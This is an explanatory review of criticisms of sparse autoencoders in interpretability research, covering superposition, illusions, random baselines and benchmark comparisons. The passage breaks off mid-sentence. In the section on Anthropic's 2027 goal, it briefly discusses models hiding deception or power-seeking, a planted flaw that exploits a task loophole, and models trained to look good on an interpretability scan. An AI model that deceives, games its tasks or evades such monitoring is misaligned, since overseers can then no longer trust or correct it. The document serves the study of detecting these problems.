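# Criticisms of sparse autoencoders and the evidence on whether interpretability is useful in practice

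## What a sparse autoencoder does and what was promised by 2027

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that people can name. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks work by studying the computation inside them. From 2023 SAEs were the field's best-known tool. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) ranked SAEs and related methods as the most popular of their kind and listed eight of their limitations. Since then a series of studies has examined whether the parts are real and whether they do anything that simpler tools cannot.

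Much of the work on SAEs comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In April 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *The Urgency of Interpretability* a goal for what interpretability should be able to do by 2027. The company has not dropped SAEs, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) called them "a valuable tool" in June of that year. But according to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team spent the past year shifting its main effort from fully decomposing models to research that could help safety work within about 18 months.

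### Neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it represents each token as a list of numbers, called the activation and written x below. In some layers the network applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, and researchers call those numbers neurons.

Reading an activation one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A well-known one in a vision model responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are usually called "polysemantic".

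SAEs rest on one explanation of this, the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A feature here is a concept or property that the model represents, though the word has no settled definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considered three without committing to one. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. Because these directions overlap slightly, features interfere, and one active feature looks like slight activity in others. If most features are absent most of the time, overlapping features are seldom active together, and a nonlinear function can filter out the faint noise that remains.

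Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in very small networks. In one experiment they made synthetic inputs with 20 features, each of them zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compressed the 20 numbers into five (h = Wx) and then reconstructed them with x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Without the ReLU, the network kept only the five most important features, however rare the features were. With the ReLU, it also kept only those five when features were common, but as they became rarer it stored more than five, in directions no longer at right angles. The team added that it was "very unclear" how far the result applied to real networks.

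Superposition and polysemantic neurons are separate things, as the essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* argues. If a layer holds more features than neurons, some neurons must serve several features, but a neuron can also serve several features without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a single on-off neuron and four features that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for feature A alone, the model's average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the ambiguous neuron even though nothing is in superposition. This makes polysemantic neurons weak evidence for the superposition hypothesis. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons may be less confusing than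 the field assumed.

### The algorithm

To train an SAE, researchers run the model over a large body of text and record the activation x at one chosen layer for every token. The SAE then learns to rebuild each x from a few entries in a long list. Its first half, the encoder, computes

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

If x has n entries, f has m, and m is normally much larger than n. Each row of W_enc is a direction, and multiplying by it measures how far x points that way. A negative entry in b_enc acts as a threshold. The function σ, in the basic version a ReLU, sets whatever falls below zero to exactly zero. The second half, the decoder, computes

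x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

which adds up the columns of W_dec, each multiplied by its entry in f. A latent is one entry in this list, together with the direction it reads in the encoder and the direction it writes in the decoder. Many papers call latents "features", which takes for granted the thing in dispute, namely that a latent matches something the model represents. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

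L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|f_i|

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Without the penalty the task would be trivial, since a list longer than x can copy x. Bricken and colleagues also subtract b_dec from x before encoding. The formulas above cover their version too, because b_enc can absorb this shift.

The loss does not measure whether a person can understand a latent or what the model goes on to do with the activation. Sparsity is used as a proxy for understandability, on the assumption that a description with few active parts is easier to understand. One advantage of leaving the model's later behaviour out of the loss is that Bricken and colleagues could use a latent's effect on the output as a separate check.

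The common measure of reconstruction is explained variance:

1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation and the sums run over many tokens. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the SAE does no better than always guessing the average. Explained variance is a proxy metric, a number that is easy to compute and that researchers assume tracks usefulness. But Sharkey and colleagues point out that a large enough SAE could give every data point its own latent, which would reconstruct the activations perfectly without explaining them.

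A toy case shows the mechanism. Take a layer with two neurons and a model that stores three features in it, at 120 degrees to one another:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only feature 2 is present, with strength 2, the activation is 2·(−0.5, 0.87) = (−1, 1.74). Both neurons are nonzero, and neither alone identifies the feature. Now suppose an SAE has three latents that read and write exactly the three feature directions, with all biases at zero. The encoder's multiplication gives (−1, 2, −1), and the ReLU turns that into the code (0, 2, 0), in which only the second latent is active. The decoder then returns 2·d₂, which is the original activation.

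The penalty matters even here. The three directions add up to zero, so the codes (1, 3, 1) and (5, 7, 5) rebuild the activation as well as (0, 2, 0) does. Their entries sum to 5 and 17, while those of (0, 2, 0) sum to 2, so (0, 2, 0) has the lowest penalty of the three. The penalty also makes the active entry slightly too small. With these directions fixed, the loss is lowest when that entry equals 2 − λ/2, so λ = 0.2 gives 1.9 instead of 2.

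Interference appears when two features occur together. If features 1 and 2 are both present with strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), the encoder produces (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the decoder rebuilds only half of the input. Such errors do little harm if they are rare. The toy case also skips the hard part of finding the three directions, which were known in advance here but are unknown in a real model.

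### Labels and scores

Training produces thousands or millions of unnamed latents. To name one, researchers collect passages on which it is strongly active and look for what the passages have in common. A language model now usually does this by reading the passages, with the latent's values marked, and writing a short description such as "text in Arabic script". To test the description, researchers have a language model use it to predict where the latent will be active in new text. The automatic interpretability score measures how well those predictions match the true values.

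Bricken and colleagues took this procedure from earlier work by Bills and colleagues on neurons, and used Claude both to write the descriptions and to test them. For each latent, Claude predicted the activity on 60 snippets of nine tokens each, or 540 predictions in all, and the score was the rank correlation between predicted and actual activity. Half of the snippets came from across the latent's whole range of activity. This guards against a known problem, that a neuron can look coherent on its strongest examples but respond to a mix of unrelated things at lower activity. Bricken and colleagues also asked Claude to judge from the description alone which next tokens a latent would make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, and chance was 50%.

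They also checked the result by hand, with one author scoring latents and neurons without knowing which was which. Scores above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median latent scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator could not even form a guess about it. Even so, a label that passes such tests remains a hypothesis about the model, and Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field has often treated such hypotheses as conclusions.

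### Detection and steering

A labelled latent has two main uses. One is detection, which means running the model on new text and raising an alarm when the latent's value passes a threshold. If there were a latent that tracked deception, it could be used to monitor the model for deception.

The established tool for the same job is the linear probe, a classifier that reads one property from activations along one direction. To train one, researchers collect texts labelled as having or lacking the property, record the model's activations x, and fit a direction w and a constant b so that w·x + b is positive for one group and negative for the other. Probes take little compute, but Sharkey and colleagues name two weaknesses. A probe finds only concepts that somebody has already thought of and defined well enough to label. It also picks up correlations, so it can succeed on information that the model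 never uses. An SAE learns its latents without labels, so it might find concepts that nobody had thought to look for. This is the main reason to use one even though it takes much more compute. The problem with correlation applies to SAE latents too, unless someone tests what happens when they are changed.

The other use, steering, makes such a change by adding a multiple of a latent's decoder direction to the activation while the model runs, so that x becomes x + αd_i. Researchers then observe how this affects the output. In the most famous demonstration, Golden Gate Claude, researchers amplified a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in an Anthropic model. Amodei recalls that the model kept bringing up the bridge, even in unrelated conversations.

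A demonstration like that shows that a latent has some effect on the model. To find out whether the SAE was needed, researchers have to compare it with a baseline, a method that is simpler or takes fewer resources, on the same task. The natural baseline for detection is a linear probe, while for steering it may be just an instruction in the prompt. Sharkey and colleagues regard fair comparison with baselines on real, non-cherry-picked tasks as the highest standard for an interpretability tool, and in early 2025 they found such comparisons still relatively uncommon.

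### What Anthropic claimed in 2023

In the paper that made SAEs popular, Bricken and colleagues trained them on 8 billion activations from a tiny language model with one layer and 512 neurons. They concentrated on an SAE with 4,096 latents. Their central claim was that latents are much more specific than neurons, because each latent tends to respond to one kind of thing.

The team's main example was the Arabic-script latent, which they acknowledged choosing because it was easy to check. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the training data, but 81% of the tokens on which this latent was active. That share rose from 25% where the latent was barely active to 98% where it was strongly active. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages. When the team trained a second model from a different random starting point, they found a latent whose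 activity correlated with the first at 0.91.

To test how much of the layer the SAE had captured, they replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Its predictions worsened by 21% as much as they would have if the layer's output had been deleted, so they reported that the latents recovered 79% of the layer's contribution. Their largest SAE, with 131,072 latents, recovered 94.5%. They advised taking these figures "with a significant grain of salt", partly because the remainder may be a very long tail of rare features. Large models have proved harder to reconstruct. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which inserting an SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4 lowered its performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

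Bricken and colleagues hoped that such a decomposition would let people monitor a network for particular features and change its behaviour in predictable ways. They said they were agnostic about whether models are really made of features or features are only a convenient description.

### The goal for 2027

By April 2025 Anthropic had extracted more than 30 million latents from Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model. Amodei wrote in an essay that he suspected even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, and that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

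Developers do not write a language model's behaviour line by line, as they would with ordinary software, and cannot explain in detail why it produces one answer rather than another. Amodei argues for interpretability because he thinks this makes harmful tendencies hard to predict and rule out. Deception is the clearest example, since tests that only observe behaviour are unreliable when a model is hiding something. Jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, are another, because people can currently discover them only by trial and error. The deadline reflects Amodei's expectation that systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He called it basically unacceptable for humanity to know nothing of how they work.

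Amodei wants the finished tool to work like a medical scan for AI models. A doctor uses an MRI to find a disease, prescribes a treatment, and scans again to see whether it is working. He wants the tool to have a high probability of finding a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power. It should also stay independent of training, because training a model to look good on the scan would make the results unreliable.

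Amodei offers one exercise as early evidence. A "red team" at Anthropic planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several "blue teams" tried to identify it. More than one succeeded, and some of those used interpretability tools productively. Amodei presents this as practical experience and says the methods still have to scale. The exercise supports the goal only modestly, because the teams that used the tools might also have succeeded without them.

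The goal is loose enough that people could disagree about whether Anthropic had met it. Amodei does not list the problems that count, and "most" requires a total, which nobody knows for a real model. Only when flaws have been planted in a model do the people who planted them know the total. He also does not specify what rate of missed problems or false alarms would qualify as reliable. "By 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year. The sentence does not mention SAEs, so success with another interpretability method would count. The goal is also easy to confuse with Amodei's separate bet in the same essay that interpretability will become a true "MRI for AI", reliable even on very advanced models, within five to ten years.

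Anthropic has since set a more modest aim. In February 2026 it said that by 1 October it would use interpretability in its pre-release assessments in a way that gives "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone", and that it was moderately confident of succeeding. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that the company retired the goal containing this aim on 19 October. Anthropic says that all its recent system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, include evidence from interpretability, but that its tests on deliberately misaligned models were less extensive than it had intended.

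## Whether the features show what a model has learned

Most SAE latents have plausible labels, and many of those labels score well, but even a latent with a high-scoring label may not match anything the model learned in training. Interpretability researchers had made this kind of mistake before SAEs became popular. They use the term "interpretability illusion" for an explanation that looks convincing on the evidence shown but fails on other data or under a causal test.

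### Two earlier illusions

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. They fed it sentences from one dataset at a time and looked at the ones that activated a neuron most strongly. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

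Other neurons showed the same problem as neuron 221. For 25 randomly chosen neurons, two annotators both found a pattern in the top ten sentences 80% of the time, and a neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. The team also tested randomly chosen directions, which have no special role in the network. Both annotators found a pattern for these 82% of the time, compared with 14% for sentences drawn at random. The team therefore could not use top examples to tell a neuron from an arbitrary direction.

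Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to geometry. BERT gives similar activations to sentences with similar meanings, and each dataset occupies its own region of activation space. Within one region, the sentences furthest along any direction are often close together, so they resemble one another. In another dataset, the sentences furthest along the same direction show a different pattern. Some patterns did hold up. In more than one dataset, the frequency of certain words rose or fell steadily as a neuron's activation increased. The team recommended testing every interpretation on several datasets.

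Causal tests look like a way out, because they measure what a direction does to the model's output. One such test is activation patching. Researchers run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", store the activation of one component, and insert it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the component matters for the task. Researchers can also patch along a single direction v of length 1, which changes the second activation x_B to

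x_B + (v·x_A − v·x_B) v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching along a direction can change the answer even if the model does not normally use that direction. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first differs between the prompts, but no later layer uses it. Later layers use the second, which could change the answer, but it is zero on both prompts. Let x_A = (1, 0) and x_B = (−1, 0), and patch along v = (1, 1)/√2. The formula gives (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). The second entry is now 1, so the answer changes. The patch has activated a normally dormant pathway, but a researcher would conclude that v carries the location of the landmark.

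Makelov and colleagues found a real case of misleading patching in a task where a model has to work out which of two names completes a sentence. Patching along one direction in a layer made that direction appear to store the position of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They also gave an example where patching found the right direction, and supported it with further tests.

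Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it can also cover intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their method. Even if they are right, the two-entry example is still mathematically correct, and it applies to steering. Adding a latent's direction can change the output even if the model never uses that direction on ordinary text.

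### Models with random weights

One way to check a method for illusions is to apply it where there is nothing learned to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia, a family of open language models, using sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

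- the ordinary trained model
- the model at "step 0", with its initial weights and no training
- a model with all weights replaced by random numbers, matched to the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- the same, except that it kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter and leave the model
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random numbers in place of the embedding each time a token occurred.

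For each SAE, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 latents, then tried to distinguish passages with the right tokens marked from those with the wrong ones marked. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to 0.5. Measures of reconstruction were also broadly similar for trained and randomised models. In the smallest models, however, the randomised versions had relatively low interpretability scores. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores separated trained from random single-layer models.

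An untrained network can yield latents that people can name because text already has the structure that SAEs look for. Every occurrence of the word "tasks" enters the network as the same list of numbers, and most words are absent at any given position. Suppose the input is x = Dz + ε, where z is a long list of mostly zero entries, the columns of D are directions, and ε is a little noise. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W produces

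Wx = (WD)z + Wε

Only the directions change, so an SAE may still be able to find the sparse list z. Real layers also contain nonlinear functions, but in toy experiments, small random networks with a ReLU preserved sparse structure and may have added to it. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving or adding to that structure matters more. The control supports the general idea, because it gives a word no stable direction and its scores fall to about chance.

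The latents did differ. In the examples from untrained and randomised models, latents are active on single words or fragments such as "papers", "tasks" or "Stark", which makes them easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured this using the entropy of each latent's activity over tokens, which is low when a latent responds to one token and high when it responds to many. The average entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in randomised ones, where the latents that did respond to many tokens tended to have worse descriptions. Only trained models produced latents that were active on many tokens and still well described, a difference hidden by an average over 100 latents. One such latent, in layer 20, responded to parts of surnames such as Dunham, Jolie and Colman and scored 0.90.

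The paper's claim became narrower when it was revised. The January 2025 version was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, which could be read to mean that SAEs find features where none exist. The new title is about metrics instead. The revised text explicitly does not claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained models than from random ones. It also points out that a random network performs a simple computation, preserving the structure of its input, and that an SAE might describe this computation faithfully.

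The evidence supports the narrower claim. A high score is evidence that a feature was learned to the extent that learned features are more likely to get one than features that only reflect the input text. If both are about equally likely to get one, a high score should not raise or lower the odds that the feature was learned, so the result does not show that a trained model's latents are meaningless.

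### SAEs with random parts

A different control keeps the trained model and restricts what the SAE can learn. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used it in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, after a preliminary test on artificial data. For the preliminary test, they built activations from features they had chosen, because nobody knows the true features of a real language model. They placed 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made about 20 of them active at a time. They also gave each SAE the correct number of latents and of active latents, which nobody could do for a real model.

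They compared four current designs. A TopK SAE keeps the k most active latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK does this across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. A Matryoshka SAE is trained as a series of nested SAEs, and each smaller one has to reconstruct the activation without the latents that the larger ones add.

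In the more realistic setting, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three recovered between 7% and 9%, almost all of them among the most common. Explained variance therefore did not indicate how many features an SAE had found. In an easier setting, where all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK found directions close to only 3 of the 3,200 features, with an explained variance of about 0.67. TopK's success on the same task shows that the data contained enough information to recover nearly all the features.

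These percentages do not carry over to language models, because the artificial features occur independently of one another, whereas theirs are correlated. TopK's advantage also did not hold in the second test, where partly random versions of it remained competitive. The experiment does show that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the features that produced them, although the few features it recovered were real.

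For the second test, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and compared them with three baselines. In the frozen-decoder baseline, the decoder's directions are random and stay fixed during training. In the soft-frozen-decoder baseline, the directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In the frozen-encoder baseline, the encoder's directions are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

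They used two measures besides explained variance and interpretability. Sparse probing picks the single latent most closely related to a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, and tests how well it predicts that concept, where guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact without altering others. A successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs in layer 12 with about 160 active latents.

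| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The interpretability score was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one with a soft-frozen decoder. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines "match" trained SAEs, which is a stronger claim than their results support. No single baseline does well on every measure. The headline figure for sparse probing (0.69) comes from the frozen decoder, and the figure for causal editing (0.73) from the soft-frozen decoder. In 30 statistical comparisons per measure, across three layers in two models, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, in 21 for sparse probing and in 20 for causal editing.

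The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, because training can partly align its directions with real features. A direction of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point has a component of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 at right angles to it. If training points that component at a real feature, the direction has a similarity of about 0.6 with the feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a decoder restricted in this way has almost no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with an arbitrary feature, but that doesn't rule out partial alignment. Their stricter version is more telling, because requiring a similarity of 0.95 shrinks the free component to 0.31, and causal editing still scored 0.68.

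Both decoder baselines also have a fully trained encoder, which determines when a latent is active. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), shuffling a trained SAE's decoder directions, so that each latent had the wrong one, left its interpretability score at 0.79. The score depends only on when a latent is active, so it doesn't measure the direction that someone would add when steering. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

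Chanin also tested an SAE with all its weights random, adjusted to have as many active latents as a trained one. It scored lower than the trained SAE on all six measures, including 0.69 against 0.79 for interpretability and 0.29 against 0.70 for causal editing, so it is wrong to say that SAEs do no better than random ones. But 0.69 is high for an SAE that has learned nothing, and a reader who saw only that score might take it for modest success. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

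### Benchmarks and their reliability

If no single score is enough, an obvious response is to use several. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, assembled eight metrics and applied them to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Four of the metrics are reconstruction, automatic interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. The others are:

- **Feature absorption** measures how often a general latent fails because a more specific one has taken over part of its job. A latent for words starting with S might be active on 95% of them and silent on the rest.
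- **Unlearning** tests whether changing latents can remove knowledge of one subject, in this case hazardous biology, and leave other knowledge intact.
- **Spurious correlation removal** starts with a classifier that has learned to use gender to predict profession, and measures how far deleting a few latents corrects it.
- **Targeted probe perturbation** deletes the latents linked to one category and checks that classifiers for other categories still work.

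The main finding was that better scores on the usual proxy metrics, reconstruction and sparsity, do not reliably lead to better scores on other metrics. Matryoshka SAEs are the clearest example. At a given sparsity, they reconstructed activations somewhat worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, but in the usual range of 40 to 200 active latents they did best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, causal editing, sparse probing, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation.

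Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the nested structure explains this. Training an SAE for sparsity encourages absorption, because one specific latent can then represent what would otherwise take both a specific and a general one. As SAEs get larger, they also tend to split general concepts into narrow ones. A Matryoshka SAE has to keep general latents, since the first latents in its list must reconstruct the input without the rest. However, the advantage often disappeared above 200 active latents, and on spurious correlation removal it did not appear in a smaller model, Pythia-160M. The team considers most of the benchmark's tasks relevant to existing practical problems, but describes sparse probing and absorption, two of the tasks on which Matryoshka SAEs did best, as diagnostic.

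Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, later audited six of its quality metrics, including a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. He repeated each evaluation with different random seeds, tracked the scores during training, and compared some of them with the ground truth on artificial data. Two of the metrics, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, did so badly that he recommends against using either.

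With 500 latents deleted, scores on both targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal fell as the SAEs trained. On artificial data, targeted probe perturbation scores at the standard setting of ten deleted latents had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how well an SAE's directions matched the true ones. For spurious correlation removal, this correlation was 0.65 with ten latents deleted, but −0.64 with 500. Even at the standard setting, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

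The other metrics did better but were noisier than researchers had assumed. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each and computed 34 scores for them. Only seven scores distinguished the variants better than chance: four measures of reconstruction, two versions of the 113-dataset sparse probing score, and one part of causal editing. For many of the rest, which variant scored best depended on the random seed. The 113-dataset probing score was the most reliable metric in the audit, which suggests that more data would help the others too.

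Chanin's audit weakens the Matryoshka example because the two metrics he rejects are among the five on which that design did best. The evidence from causal editing and absorption remains, although he did not audit absorption. Noise could also explain the weak link between proxies and other results, because two noisy scores can disagree even if they measure the same thing. In Chanin's tests, the metrics ranked very different SAEs in a moderately similar order, with an average correlation of 0.44, but the correlation was only 0.08 for similar SAEs.

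The same problem affects the comparison with random baselines. Chanin estimates that two SAEs, each evaluated once, must differ by about 0.035 on the original one-latent probing score for the difference to be meaningful. The trained SAE and the frozen decoder in the table above differ by 0.03. Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three seeds, which lowers the threshold, but a small difference on such an imprecise metric is weak evidence that the two SAEs are equally good.

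## How sparse autoencoders compare with simpler tools

SAEBench and the random baselines mostly compare one SAE with another. Someone who wants to detect or steer a concept also needs to know whether an SAE works better than a tool that takes less effort to build. Several teams tested this from early 2025 onwards, and the simpler tool usually performed better.

### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 methods of detection and steering on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, it used 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google trained for these models. This choice favours SAEs, because every concept was already the label of an SAE latent.

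Most of the other methods need labelled examples. For each concept, the language model GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that included the concept, and Gemma's ordinary responses to 72 instructions served as examples without it. Each example cost less than $0.00006, so the training set for one concept cost under a cent. The test set also contained harder negative examples that used a word related to the concept in a different sense.

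To test steering, the team gave the model ten everyday instructions per concept and steered it at 14 different strengths. They picked the best strength on five of the instructions and scored the responses to the other five. A language model acted as judge and gave each response 0, 1 or 2 for three things: how well it included the concept (c), how well it followed the instruction (i) and how fluent it was (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

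3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A response with scores of 2, 1 and 1 gets an overall score of 3/(0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2, slightly less than its ordinary average of 1.33. A response with scores of 2, 0 and 2 has the same ordinary average but an overall score of 0, because a 0 on any of the three makes the overall score 0. A model that writes fluently about the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question therefore scores 0. This matters because stronger steering made every method worse at following instructions.

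The team measured detection by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a method scores a random text with the concept higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The table shows averages over the four layers.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
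| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled data | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | not tested | 0.914 |

Steering by prompting means putting an instruction to include the concept before the user's own instruction. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1, which the team introduced, learns a single direction that is used both to detect the concept and to steer toward it. Difference-in-means, the simplest of the trained methods, subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it and uses the result as the direction.

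Prompting had the best average score for steering, but only because of its results on the larger Gemma model. Its score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while LoRA's fell from 0.64 to 0.59. On the smaller model, LoReFT, another lightweight fine-tuning method, did about as well as prompting. SAEs steered better than linear probes. Difference-in-means beat SAEs in only 58.7% of comparisons, with ties counted as half, while prompting beat them in 94.5%.

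The SAE's detection score depended heavily on how Wu and colleagues chose the latent. In the main test, they used the latent whose published label was the concept. When they instead ignored the labels and picked the latent that best separated the training examples, the average AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, closing about 90% of the gap to difference-in-means. Since the SAE was the same both times, it must often have contained a latent that could detect the concept but wasn't the one labelled with it. Much of the poor detection score therefore came from bad labels. Wu and colleagues point out that automatic labels tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts.

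This is only a partial defence of SAEs. Choosing the better latent required the same labelled examples as difference-in-means, which still did slightly better. A classifier that only counts words also scored 0.914, so the task was not very hard. Word counts may have worked partly because GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote most of the negative ones, so the two models' writing habits could help distinguish the classes.

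Choosing latents with labelled data did not improve steering. A latent can be active whenever a concept is present without making the model write about that concept. Similarly, linear probes had one of the best scores for detecting concepts but one of the worst for steering.

### A reply on steering

Jørgensen and Hansen argued in *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026) that AxBench had underestimated SAEs, because well-chosen latents steer much better. They chose latents using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent and each tag, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which the latent was active, and tested how well that share predicted the tag. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with a low "output score", an estimate of how well a latent can steer, and then kept the 50 best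 pairs of latent and tag. They tried 20 steering strengths for each latent.

At several of the 11 sites Jørgensen and Hansen used, the latents they selected steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but prompting still did better. Randomly chosen latents with their published labels did about as badly as in AxBench, so the improvement came from how the researchers selected and labelled latents. The output score contributed only modestly.

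Jørgensen and Hansen's method needs text that people have tagged by topic, so it loses the advantage of working without labelled data. It also starts with latents that match some tag well, whereas a user normally starts with a concept and needs a way to steer towards it. They present choosing a separate steering strength for each latent as another difference from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues report that they also chose the strength separately for every concept.

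The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it seems because LoRA's score comes from AxBench's 500 concepts, not the new ones. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts than on AxBench's, possibly because the model understood the simpler labels better. LoRA might also have scored higher if Jørgensen and Hansen had tested it on the new concepts.

The steering results are good evidence that some latents cause what their labels describe. On the concept score alone, the selected latents mostly closed the gap to prompting, so the remaining gap came largely from fluency and following instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" to the model. They expect it to be more useful in research, where it can confirm that a label is right, than in products.

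### Probes under difficult conditions

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for conditions where SAEs should beat ordinary probes. A linear probe uses thousands of numbers, so it can easily pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A probe that uses only a few meaningful SAE latents might avoid this, especially when labels are scarce or unreliable.

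The team collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether a tweet expresses happiness or whether an athlete plays basketball. They ran Gemma-2-9B on each text and recorded the activation at the last token. To build an SAE probe, they computed the SAE latents from that activation, kept the 16 or 128 that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a classifier on those. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained on the original activations, including logistic regression, which is an ordinary linear probe.

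With so many datasets and SAEs, some SAE probe was bound to beat the baselines somewhere by luck. To guard against this, Kantamneni and colleagues used a test they call the "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured its AUROC on separate test data. They did this once with only the baselines and once with SAE probes added. If SAE probes are a useful addition, the test AUROC should be higher when they are included.

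With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe did best in validation on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. The team then made the task harder in four ways:

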